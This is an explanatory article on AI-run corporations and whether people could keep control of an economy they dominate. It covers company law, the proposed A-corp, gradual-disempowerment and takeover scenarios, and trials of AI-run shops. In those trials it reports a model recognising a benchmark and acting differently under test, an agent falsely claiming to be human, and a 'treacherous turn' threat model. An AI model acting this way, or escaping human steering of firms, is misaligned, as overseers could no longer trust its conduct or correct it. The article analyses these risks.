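# AI-Run Corporations and Human Control of the Economy: Taxation, Redistribution and Sector Restrictions

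## What an AI-run corporation is and how companies are steered today

An AI-run corporation is a company in which AI systems make the management decisions, whoever owns it. Like any other company, it can hold money, rent premises, hire people and sell to customers. But AI agents, rather than a chief executive and senior staff, decide what to sell, what to charge, which supplier to pay and what to do with the profit. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as buying, contracting or running software, without a person approving each step.

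If companies of this kind came to hold much of an economy's assets, people could lose the ability to direct them. Disempowerment means that people can no longer change how the economy or the state works. A firm or an economy is steerable while people can still redirect it, restrain it or shut it down through owners, law or votes. Neither condition depends on wealth, so a population that lived comfortably on payments from firms it could not overrule would still be disempowered.

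Discussions of AI-run corporations often conflate three arrangements. Most companies that use AI are human-run firms with AI tools, in which software drafts contracts or sets prices and a manager who can override it answers for the result. Such a firm is not an AI-run corporation, however much software it uses. In a human-owned, AI-run firm, people own the shares and collect the profit while AI agents manage the business, and the owners may learn of a decision only afterwards, or never. In an ownerless firm, no person holds a share or membership, and the profit stays inside the company.

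The distinction between human-run and AI-run firms is blurry in practice, since a manager who approves every AI recommendation without reading it runs the firm in name only. The distinction between firms with human owners and firms with no owner is clearer, because a human owner can replace the AI manager or take the money out, while an ownerless firm has no one who can do either.

### Legal personhood and the five levers

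Legal personhood is the legal capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Corporations have it, and so do limited liability companies (LLCs), a simpler and more flexible form common among small American businesses. It does not imply consciousness or a right to vote. It exists for convenience, since a supplier can deal with the company itself rather than a changing group of shareholders and employees, and the company continues after all of them have left. Most companies also have limited liability, which means that owners who have done nothing wrong themselves can lose what they invested but not their other property.

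In the United States, companies cannot vote, but they have more rights than the basic definition suggests. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) lists the rights that would come with control of a legal entity, including privacy, legal counsel, freedom from unreasonable search, equal protection of the laws, free speech and spending on political campaigns.

People steer ordinary companies with five levers: owners, workers, customers, courts and the state.

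Owners have the most direct means of steering a company. Delaware dominates the American market for company registrations, and the *Board of directors* section of the Delaware Code lets holders of a majority of the voting shares remove any director or the whole board, with or without cause. There are exceptions; for example, if directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can normally remove them only for cause. Owners can also sell their shares or refuse to put in more capital.

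Workers steer a company because it cannot act without them. They can strike, resign, argue with an instruction, or report a crime to the authorities. Customers can take their money elsewhere, which puts strong pressure on a restaurant but little on the only water supplier in town.

Courts can order a company to pay damages or to stop an activity. Normally a claimant can collect only from the company's own assets, but a judge can sometimes hold the owners personally liable. Lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil, and it applies when owners have left the company with too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide a fraud. The state gives a company its legal existence and can dissolve it. It also taxes, licenses, inspects and prosecutes companies.

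Each of these ways of steering a company depends on certain conditions. Owners can steer a company only if it has owners, workers only if it needs their labor, and courts only if they can identify a defendant and reach property. AI management does not necessarily remove any of these conditions by itself, but it makes possible companies that lack several of them at once.

### How far present law allows AI management

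Delaware law requires a corporation to be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors, and every director must be a natural person, meaning a human being. According to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, on the law blog California Corporate & Securities Law, California and Nevada have the same rule, and Nevada also requires directors to be at least 18. An AI system therefore cannot sit on the board of a corporation in any of these states. In a 2025 law journal note, Daeenabi argued that legislators should relax the rule and let companies appoint AI directors.

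The Delaware rule requires less than it appears to, however, because a company needs only one human director. The phrase "under the direction of" leaves room for delegation, and the section on officers, the executives who handle daily business, does not require them to be human. Its provisions for officers to sign documents and resign by written notice are an awkward fit for software with no legal standing of its own, but a company can follow an AI system's decisions without giving it a title. The rule ensures that there is a human director whom shareholders can remove and plaintiffs can name, but not that this person actually decides anything.

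The rules for LLCs are looser still. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that existing law already allowed an LLC with no members (its owners) and with software in charge. The argument relies on a gap in the model LLC statute that several states had adopted. That statute dissolves an LLC once it has had no members for 90 consecutive days. The 90-day period exists because an LLC can lose its members innocently, for example when a parent who was the sole member of a family company dies and the children have 30 days to decide whether to join. But the statute's list of rules that founders may not waive does not include the 90-day rule. Founders could therefore agree to waive it, put software in control, and plan from the start for a company with no members.

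Such a company could open a bank account, own property and hire a lawyer if someone sued it. Bayern's running example was a network of vending machines whose software pays people to restock them. The permission of a single state would be enough, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was organized to its internal affairs.

Bayern credits the idea of an ownerless company to the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who in 1986 imagined a corporation that buys back all its own shares. Bayern showed an easier way to create one, using a legal form that anyone can register. The argument depends on a gap in a statute, and Bayern acknowledged that the gap might be an oversight, which a legislature could correct in a sentence. The argument was also about what the law permitted in 2014, not about a company that anyone had formed.

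Bayern thought the result might be useful. A business that owed nobody a profit could charge less, and a state could require it, as a condition of its existence, to pay an annual fee, keep an electronic address for court papers, and pay any judgment against it. LoPucki accepted the legal analysis but argued that companies with no human controllers would do best in crime, because they are hard to catch and impossible to punish. In LoPucki's account, an algorithm in control of one company could also register others and put more algorithms in charge of them. LoPucki found that the loophole extends beyond American LLCs to a large majority of the entity forms in most countries, and doubted that any one government could close it while states compete for registrations.

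Wyoming and Tennessee have since passed laws for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), companies whose members govern them at least partly through smart contracts. A smart contract is a program, usually on a shared public ledger called a blockchain, that carries out agreed terms automatically when a stated condition occurs. In 2021, the *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* created a type of LLC that founders could declare to be "algorithmically managed". Management then fell to the smart contract unless the founding documents provided otherwise.

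Wyoming retreated from this within a year or so. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) gives management of a DAO to its members, either alone or together with the smart contracts. A DAO must dissolve when it is no longer under the control of at least one natural person, or when all its members have withdrawn, and any interested party can ask a court to enforce this. This closes the loophole Bayern had found for companies of this type. The act also requires that every smart contract a DAO uses be open to modification.

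Tennessee stayed closer to Wyoming's first version. The Tennessee Code (2022) still lets founders place management in the smart contract alone. At least one member must sign the founding papers, and the Tennessee General Assembly allowed such a company to form only if its code can be amended.

Neither statute was written specifically for AI executives. Wyoming's definition of a smart contract covers actions such as transferring an asset or administering votes when specified conditions occur, whereas an AI agent that sets business strategy chooses among actions nobody listed beforehand. The statutes matter more as precedents, because they establish that a legislature can recognize a company in which code does some or all of the managing. Wyoming's amendment is also an early case of a legislature requiring one human to remain in control, though it doesn't specify how much control that person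 must exercise.

### The A-corp and the argument from resources

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, the most developed design for a legal form made for AI-run companies. The authors' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, describes it as "Owned by humans, run by AIs". An A-corp is one kind of AI-run corporation, whose human owners are named on record. In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress its own bill for AI-run companies.

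The A-corp has legal personhood, so it owns property, makes contracts, and sues or is sued in its own name. Unlike an ordinary company, it acts only through a digital signature. When the company is created, an AI manager receives a private key, a secret code that lets software sign a transaction so that others can check its origin. Any act signed for the company is legally the company's act, and no unsigned act is. The manager can issue narrower permissions to other agents, for example allowing one copy to inspect network settings and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier checks the permission and doesn't need to know which AI system is using it. If a subordinate agent misuses a broad permission, the A-corp cannot argue that the agent exceeded its authority, because the law does not treat the agent as separate from the company.

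Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability, at least at first, but would keep veil piercing and accept heavier liability for owners if experience called for it. They doubt that pressure on owners would be enough, because people use AI agents to avoid supervising each step, and a penalty doesn't deter someone who could not have prevented the harm. They therefore want a way to act on the agents directly.

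They call their mechanism the resource constraint thesis. They define an agent as anything that behaves so as to bring about particular outcomes. Reaching any outcome takes resources such as money, stock, energy and licenses. The most important resource is compute, the chips and processing time needed to run AI systems. An agent cannot run without compute, and having more lets it run more copies and longer chains of reasoning. If an A-corp holds these resources, a court can seize them when the company commits a wrong or breaks a contract. Seizure makes the agent's goal harder to reach, and a competent agent will take that into account beforehand. The argument does not require the agent to feel fear or want anything in the human sense.

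The same logic is supposed to keep order inside the company. A manager that gives broad powers to an agent with different goals risks losing everything the company holds, so it will delegate carefully. A-corps that delegate badly will run out of money and disappear.

How much control this gives the law depends on conditions that may not hold. An agent that can buy compute outside any A-corp has less to lose, which is one reason the proposal would eventually make registration mandatory for AI agents that act in public. An agent with a short-term aim, or one that expects to finish before a court can act, loses little from a later seizure. The owner could also take all the assets as dividends and close the company, which gives the agent less reason to guard them. Arbel and colleagues reply that the owner of a successful A-corp might rationally pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some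 of the assets for its own goals. That would preserve the incentive, but part of the company's wealth would go to purposes that no human chose.

The law can influence these agents only if they value resources and look after them, and a manager like that has a standing reason to make the company bigger. This leads to the objection that successful A-corps will accumulate assets until AIs control a large part of the economy, bringing rampant inequality and a gradual loss of human power. Arbel and colleagues first reply that, without A-corps, the returns from automating human labor may well go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. They add that a government can tax what A-corps hold and transfer the proceeds to workers who lose their jobs, or to everyone as a basic income. Such a tax may distort behavior less than a tax on people, since AIs may have no leisure to prefer over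 work. Their safeguards against the loss of human power are political. People will still vote, and they can bar AI from critical sectors, let A-corps grow only as they earn a record of trustworthiness, or require developers to vary their training methods so that AI systems do not all end up with the same goals. This answer takes up only a few paragraphs of the paper, and it assumes that the state can still find these companies, collect taxes from them and legislate against their wishes.

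## How AI-run corporations could take the economy out of human control

The disempowerment objection is a chain of five claims. First, companies with AI managers outcompete companies with human ones. Second, the AI-run companies stop needing workers. Third, they trade mainly with one another instead of with households. Fourth, what they produce drifts away from what people want. Fifth, they reinvest their profits, so their share of the economy's assets keeps growing. None of these claims requires an AI system to rebel, break the law or conspire with another, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others.

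### Gradual disempowerment and the production web

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the best-known version of the argument. It holds that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Both also need human labor and thought, so anyone who wants a rich company or a strong state has a reason to keep people alive, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is hard to recognize because no society has ever been without it.

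If AI did most jobs more cheaply, the economy would no longer depend on human workers, and people would be less able to steer it deliberately. People without wages have less to spend, and companies respond less to customers who spend less. Managers and officials who wanted to keep people in these roles would come under pressure from rivals who did not, and would eventually lose their positions to them. Problems in one part of society would also spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that profit on influencing laws and public opinion, which would let them replace more workers.

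The paper distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks, and with it their influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer obtain enough resources to meet their basic needs. Much less has to go wrong for relative disempowerment to occur. It can happen while prices are low and living standards are rising, so it might attract little opposition.

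The argument makes three large assumptions. The first is that AI will become competitive in almost every role, including decision-making. The second is that institutions treat people well mainly because people are useful, although most rich countries pay pensions to people who will never work again. The third is that governments will fail to act together even when they see the problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies, including taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of important decisions and limits on the assets AI systems can own, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

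Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had told a similar story four years earlier. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), technology companies sell "management assistant" software that analyzes a company's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. It can also direct staff on managers' behalf, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities start trading with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from other companies. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their human workers, who receive very generous retirement packages, and households have plenty of cheap goods.

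Human controls then fail one at a time. Banks are too slow for the web, so its companies switch to digital currencies and auditors can no longer trace payments. Nobody can make a legal case against the companies, because competition law is based on consumer welfare and prices are very low. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web's well-defended facilities for their basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, and humanity dies out.

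Critch describes several versions of this scenario. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. In the fastest version, decentralized autonomous organizations come to dominate within about a year and give homeowners free cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. Critch concludes that competitive pressure could produce the same result whoever automates first, so fixing or shutting down one company might not prevent it.

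The versions differ in who does what, but they share their most important assumptions: competition is fierce, governments fall behind, and the companies' real objectives include no lasting concern for people. Critch describes those objectives as opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices in the early days of the software. Changing any of these assumptions could change the ending, so the story works better as a description of a mechanism than as a forecast. Extinction would also require more than a loss of economic control, since people could lose their say over production and still have farmland.

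### Where the chain could break

Even if AI agents become good managers, their advantage will vary by industry. A human-run company can use the same AI as a tool, so an AI-run rival's advantage is that it doesn't have to wait for human approval or pay people to give it. That matters a great deal in online advertising, where prices change by the second, but much less in shipbuilding, where a vessel can take years to build. A company with a patent or a local monopoly, such as a water supplier, can keep slow human managers without losing customers.

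*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a stronger pressure, in which AI-managed operations set the pace, other companies need more AI to keep up, and attempts at oversight only confirm that people can't follow what is happening. Replacing human managers then seems inevitable, although nobody set out to give up authority. Eventually, infrastructure and markets depend so heavily on AI that removing it would risk a collapse. This dependence adds to the argument from competition by explaining why people might be unable to reverse a change they had come to regret.

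Humans may also begin to lose control of the economy before any company counts as AI-run. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. These teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work departs from the values people would have expressed on their own. Economically important work could then move away from those values while humans still formally held every job.

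AI management does not by itself eliminate workers. An AI system could run a cleaning company with 500 cleaners, and the vending-machine company that Bayern imagined pays people to restock it. For workers to lose their power over companies, machines have to take over nearly all jobs, physical as well as office. Fifty technicians whom nobody can replace could shut down a power grid by striking, while a strike by 50,000 replaceable clerks might stop very little. But the technicians would be bargaining for themselves, and they might care more about pay than about public control of the grid. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, accepts a broader point about labor, that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint would disappear once AI made human labor obsolete.

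Trade between companies is already normal. A steel mill may never sell to a household, but it depends on people who buy cars. In Critch's production web, the chain of orders need not end with a human buyer. One machine maker supplies another, which builds more factories for machines. That demand can last only if someone wants growth for its own sake, or wants something else that no person asked for. If the owners want income, somebody has to make the things they will spend it on, so some production must still serve human buyers. Trade without human buyers can therefore last only if the companies' aims have already drifted or their profits never reach a person. Even in an economy that does serve human buyers, most people could lose influence if a small number of owners did most of the buying.

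The claim that production drifts from what people want is the most disputed of the five. Critics of Critch's story have asked why a company would keep producing things that don't benefit its shareholders if its AI manager pursues their goals. One answer is that competition can lead boards to reduce their oversight. A board might at first meet its AI chief executive often and correct its decisions, but the meetings slow the company down and rivals have stopped holding them, so the board holds fewer. Each cut makes sense given what the other companies are doing, but leaves more decisions that the board would have made differently. Every board might prefer that all of them slow down, but none gains by slowing down alone, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made a related point in an interview with Rob Wiblin, saying that even if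 everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with its user, ordinary competition would still create a race to the bottom.

People sometimes solve problems like this with common rules, such as factory safety laws and fishing quotas, which exist because competitors could not restrain themselves individually. The story of the boards is therefore as much an argument for common rules on oversight as a prediction that oversight will disappear.

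In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He points out that people were cloning DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, for very small sums, and sees no reason why AI should not be fairly decentralized, with checks and balances and plenty of human ownership. The question is fair, since nobody directs a market economy as a whole. But the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues does not require anyone to have been in charge. They claim that the system depended on people, and that this kept its results within limits people could live with. Wide ownership would give people an income and a formal right to direct the companies, but the companies still would not need their labor, and the right would help people keep control only if they used it.

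Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to gradual scenarios in general, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička thinks it unlikely that feedback would only make matters worse and that society would slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as these scenarios describe. People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its effects, so the expectation of powerful AI could cause political movements and serious conflict before the AI arrives. Different countries would adopt it at different speeds, and some trends would reverse. Drawing on a history of military technology, Jedlička adds that people decide whether to use what an invention makes possible.

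The criticism gives reason to think a smooth slide into disempowerment is less likely, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Workers who strike while companies still need them have leverage that they may not have ten years later, so public alarm is much more useful if it comes early. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their wealth to weaken this kind of opposition.

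### How fast a share of assets could grow

The claim about reinvestment is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose companies earn a return *r* on their assets each year, pay tax on it at rate *t*, and hand a share *d* of what is left to their owners. Their assets then grow at the rate

g = r(1 − t)(1 − d)

Suppose a group of AI-run companies holds 1% of all assets, earns 20% a year, and pays no tax or dividends, so *g* is 20%. All other assets grow at 3%.

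The easiest way to follow the companies' share, *s*, is through the odds, s/(1 − s), which are simply their assets divided by everyone else's. Their assets grow by a factor of 1.20 a year and everyone else's by 1.03, so the odds grow by a factor of 1.20/1.03, or about 1.165. The odds start at 1/99, and they reach 1 when the companies hold half of everything. The number of years, *n*, therefore satisfies

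(1.20/1.03)ⁿ = 99

n = ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.03) = 4.595/0.1528 ≈ 30 years

With total assets of 100 at the start, the path looks like this:

| Year | AI-run companies' assets | All other assets | AI-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 10 | 6 | 133 | 4% |
| 20 | 38 | 179 | 18% |
| 30 | 237 | 240 | 50% |
| 40 | 1,470 | 323 | 82% |

The companies remain a minor part of the economy for a decade. A legislature that waited until the companies held a tenth of all assets would begin work in about year 16 and have roughly 14 years before they held half.

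The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. With a 10% return, the companies would need 70 years to reach a half share, and with a 5% return, about 240. If they earned 20% but paid out 85% of that, their assets would grow at 3% like everyone else's, and their share would never rise. An ownerless company has no shareholders to pay, so its *d* is zero.

A constant return of 20% is unrealistic. Companies take their best opportunities first, so later investments earn less. As AI-run companies multiply, competition between them lowers prices, which passes some of the gain to customers. They also run into limits on electricity, land and chips, and they can't keep growing at 20% by selling to customers whose incomes grow at 3%. In the example, the growth of total assets rises from about 3% a year at the start to more than 11% in year 30, much faster than rich countries are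 used to.

But a falling return may not delay the result by much. Suppose the return drops in a straight line as the companies' share rises, from 20% when they own almost nothing to 3% when they own everything. They would still own half after about 36 years, because most of the drop comes late. The delay would be much longer if the return started low or fell while the companies were still small.

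The formula also leaves out conversions, in which an existing company hands its management to AI and all its assets move into the AI-run category at once, without any growth. Much of the early change in Critch's story happens this way, and a wave of conversions could take the AI-run share past half in far less than 30 years. Human-run companies might also grow faster than 3% by buying cheap supplies from AI-run ones, or more slowly by losing customers to them.

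Competition favours companies that pay their owners nothing, but the same arithmetic shows that it would be slow to drive those that pay a little out of business. Suppose two AI-run companies both earn 20% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other pays out 5% of its profit and so grows at 19%. If they start at the same size, the company that pays dividends takes about 83 years to fall to half the size of its rival. A modest duty to owners or to the public therefore need not ruin a company.

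A share of assets is also different from control. If millions of pension savers own the AI-run companies and can replace the managers, the savers have a good deal of control over assets they do not manage. If half of all assets are divided among thousands of rival AI systems, no single system controls half the economy. The type of asset can also matter more than the size of the share. Companies that process payments or balance the power grid could have more power over a country than companies that own its office buildings.

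### What losing control would mean

People can lose power in several ways, and some are much worse than others. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can get them to do things they would not otherwise do. Incapacitation means people lose the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something meaningful to do. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

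Bales also distinguishes power over other people from the power to do things. Money, factories and computers mainly give their holder the second kind, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cured cancer, for example, would get rich and make other people healthier. AI-run companies could therefore become wealthy without people losing anything. People would lose something only if the companies bought up things in limited supply, such as land, used their wealth to control people, or changed the world in ways that made it harder for people to live well.

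In Bales's account, the more severe outcomes depend largely on how open-ended the AI systems' goals are. Bales's example is a stock-trading system meant to make as much money as it can, with no limit on when or how. A narrow goal for the same system would be to advise on one particular trade within the next minute. Maximizing a company's profit is clearly an open-ended goal, while running one bakery and paying out what it earns is much closer to a narrow one. The goal founders give an AI manager, and whether the profit leaves the company, could therefore matter as much as the fact that the manager is an AI system.

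A comfortable population with no say over the companies that support it would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Bales describes a similar case on a far larger scale, in which people keep most of Earth's resources and flourish there while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. On one view Bales discusses, the comfortable population might also count as dominated, because the ability to control people illegitimately is a form of domination even if nobody uses it.

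Bales wrote about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, and deliberately left aside the possibility that the world becomes too complex for people to direct. The three categories apply to AI-run companies more easily than the argument about how likely they are. Bales considers the case for the most radical outcomes speculative. AI systems would gain from power over people only while they were strong enough to control people but still needed human labor or feared human resistance, and only if force served them better than trade. AI-run companies begin by trading, so violent domination is a less natural result for them. But Bales adds that economic pressure can also be a way of holding power over others.

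People can lose influence and later regain it, so a low level of influence today is not the same as a high chance of never recovering it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Permanently disempowered people might still be numerous and prosperous, and might even keep their formal authority.

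Human control of the economy depends as much on people's ability to reverse course as on the share of assets that AI-run companies hold. If these companies held 60% of a country's assets, people would still control the economy if courts could replace the companies' managers and enforce the change. People might lose control even at 20% if that share included the power grid and the payment system and nobody could switch them off without interrupting food deliveries.

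### The "compared to what?" reply

Arbel and colleagues answer the objection by asking "Compared to what?" They argue that automation would continue without A-corps and that a few AI developers might collect the returns. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a ban on the legal form to preserve the present economy. It also has some force on inequality, since the government can probably tax profit more easily in a registered company with a named owner than in a developer's subsidiaries.

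The reply is less convincing about where the money would end up. A-corps need AI models and compute, and many would rent both. If there were only a few suppliers, they could raise prices until they took much of the A-corps' profit, and the same developers would collect the gains through an extra layer of companies. One person could also own thousands of A-corps unless the law prevented it. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues concede that where the gains would go is a hard economic question that depends on how several markets respond to price changes. They refer readers to Goldstein and Salib's 2025 paper *AI Is Not A Natural Monopoly*. If AI is indeed not a natural monopoly, the gains in a world without A-corps may be less concentrated than the reply suggests.

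Who receives the money is also a separate question from who makes the decisions. A dominant AI developer would be a serious problem, but as long as people ran it, shareholders could remove its directors, employees could refuse instructions, and a legislature could summon its chief executive. An economy of A-corps might spread income more widely while leaving fewer people able to challenge corporate decisions. There are also other options, since human managers could use AI without handing over their companies, and governments could tax AI developers directly or take a public stake in them.

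### Rival companies as a check

Arbel and colleagues also respond to the worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave. They argue that A-corps would be numerous and would benefit from trade and order, so if one threatened that order, the others would have a reason to act together against it. They cite research on medieval merchants, who relied on private judges at the fairs of Champagne. In their view, the tools each A-corp developed to monitor its own agents could also help people monitor A-corps, and a company that can lawfully accumulate assets and spend them on its goals has less to gain by going rogue.

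Enforcement by companies might work well against thieves and saboteurs, because companies lose money when someone robs their suppliers, and AI agents may spot fraud faster than the police do. But enforcement is expensive and benefits everyone, so each company would prefer that the others pay for it. Companies that relied on the same AI model might also fail in the same way at the same time, leaving few rivals to act as a check.

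Bales similarly suggests that in a world with several competing AI systems, people might ally with some against others, and a system that used force would risk retaliation. Trade might make force even less attractive. In a footnote, however, Bales cites research finding that trade between two countries lowered the risk of war between them, while trade with many partners could raise it, because each country depended less on peace with any one of the others. Bales notes that, applied to AI, this might mean trade keeps the peace best when there is just one advanced AI system. Arbel and colleagues, by contrast, are counting on there being several.

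Rivalry offers even less protection against gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any company going rogue. Each company can obey the law, pay its suppliers and do what its competitors do. In Critch's story, competition pushes people out of the decisions, so adding competitors would not help and could speed up the process. The order that A-corps would defend also protects their own property and contracts, so they would share an interest in defending it against a thief and a similar interest in resisting a legislature that wanted to raise their taxes or close an industry to them.

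## What AI-run businesses have done in tests and in practice

The disempowerment objection depends first on AI being able to run a business competently, since AI-run companies could not otherwise take over an economy. Developers have tested this in simulations, in a few real shops and on freelance jobs. The results give some idea of how soon AI managers might outcompete human ones, but much less idea of whether people could stop them. An owner may still be able to close a shop that an AI runs profitably the same afternoon, and a company with no owner could be beyond anyone's control even while losing money.

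### An AI shopkeeper in an office

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The model, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack. Anthropic told it to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero.

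Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work of restocking the refrigerator for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment. The customers were real, but nearly all of them worked for Anthropic.

Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, and it refused requests for dangerous ones. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It gave employees a 25% discount, although almost every customer was an employee. After one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. For about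 a day it also claimed to be a person, and promised to make deliveries wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

A second phase went better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025). Claudius ran on newer models and had a customer database, a web browser, and stock records showing what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made the shop slower and more expensive but stopped it from making promises it could not keep.

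Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour tripled the number of refunds and approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic points out that both ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. An AI supervisor may therefore miss the same mistakes as the agent it supervises, which is a problem for the A-corp proposal because it relies on an AI manager to control its subordinate agents.

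People remained in charge throughout. Claudius could not pay suppliers, so a human checked every purchase. Anthropic's staff stopped the agents from signing a contract for future delivery of onions, which a 1958 American law forbids, and from hiring a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. When a customer convinced Claudius that an employee named Mihir had won an election for chief executive, the people running the experiment had to reinstate Seymour. These interventions worked because the owners were nearby and found the shop entertaining, and someone who owned 1,000 such shops would notice far fewer mistakes.

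The agents did worse with less friendly customers. Anthropic let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try to trick an AI-run vending machine in their newsroom. Futurism reported that it started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes similar behavior elsewhere. It states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff, and that they often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. Anthropic suspects that this comes from training models to be helpful. If so, developers can train it away, which may produce a manager that is harder to cheat but also less concerned about the people it deals with.

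### A simulated year of trading

Simulations let developers compare many models under the same conditions. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and one vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists what the model has to handle, including stock, prices, daily fees, late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. The score is the model's bank balance at the end of the year.

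In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported these averages:

| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times what the best model in the table earned. It calculated that figure rather than having a person run the simulated machine for a year. Small differences between models also mean little. Andon Labs' public leaderboard, *Vending-Bench 2*, gives Opus 5 a margin of error of about $2,100 either way, which is more than its lead over Grok 4.7.

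The scores cannot be used as the rate of return in a forecast of how fast AI-run companies would grow. Turning $500 into $15,515 in a year is a return of about 3,000%, but a single vending machine can use only a limited amount of money.

Models can also recognize the test. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, ranked only 12th. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the model recalled the benchmark's paper, including how the simulation determines demand. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the simulation contains suppliers that cheat and go out of business. But a model that behaves differently because it expects a trick may run a real company better or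 worse, and more or less honestly, than its test results suggest.

### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs has since put AI agents in charge of businesses that are open to the public. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna watches the shop through security cameras.

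Soon after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders said this was unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders were right, and by September the $100,000 was down to $60,000 and sales were far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that pace the rest would last another seven or eight months, although opening costs probably made the first months unusually expensive. The reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. Sodas had to be ordered from Luna over a telephone, and Luna misheard the brand name and replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

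One of the clerks told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if the clerk ran the store and the AI, Luna, had a checklist. Luna tracked deliveries and wrote to suppliers. It also kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a stray coaster and asking the clerk to pick it up. The clerk sometimes ignored instructions to check the back room because that would have left the sales floor unattended, but still called Luna a "decent manager" who was flexible about time off.

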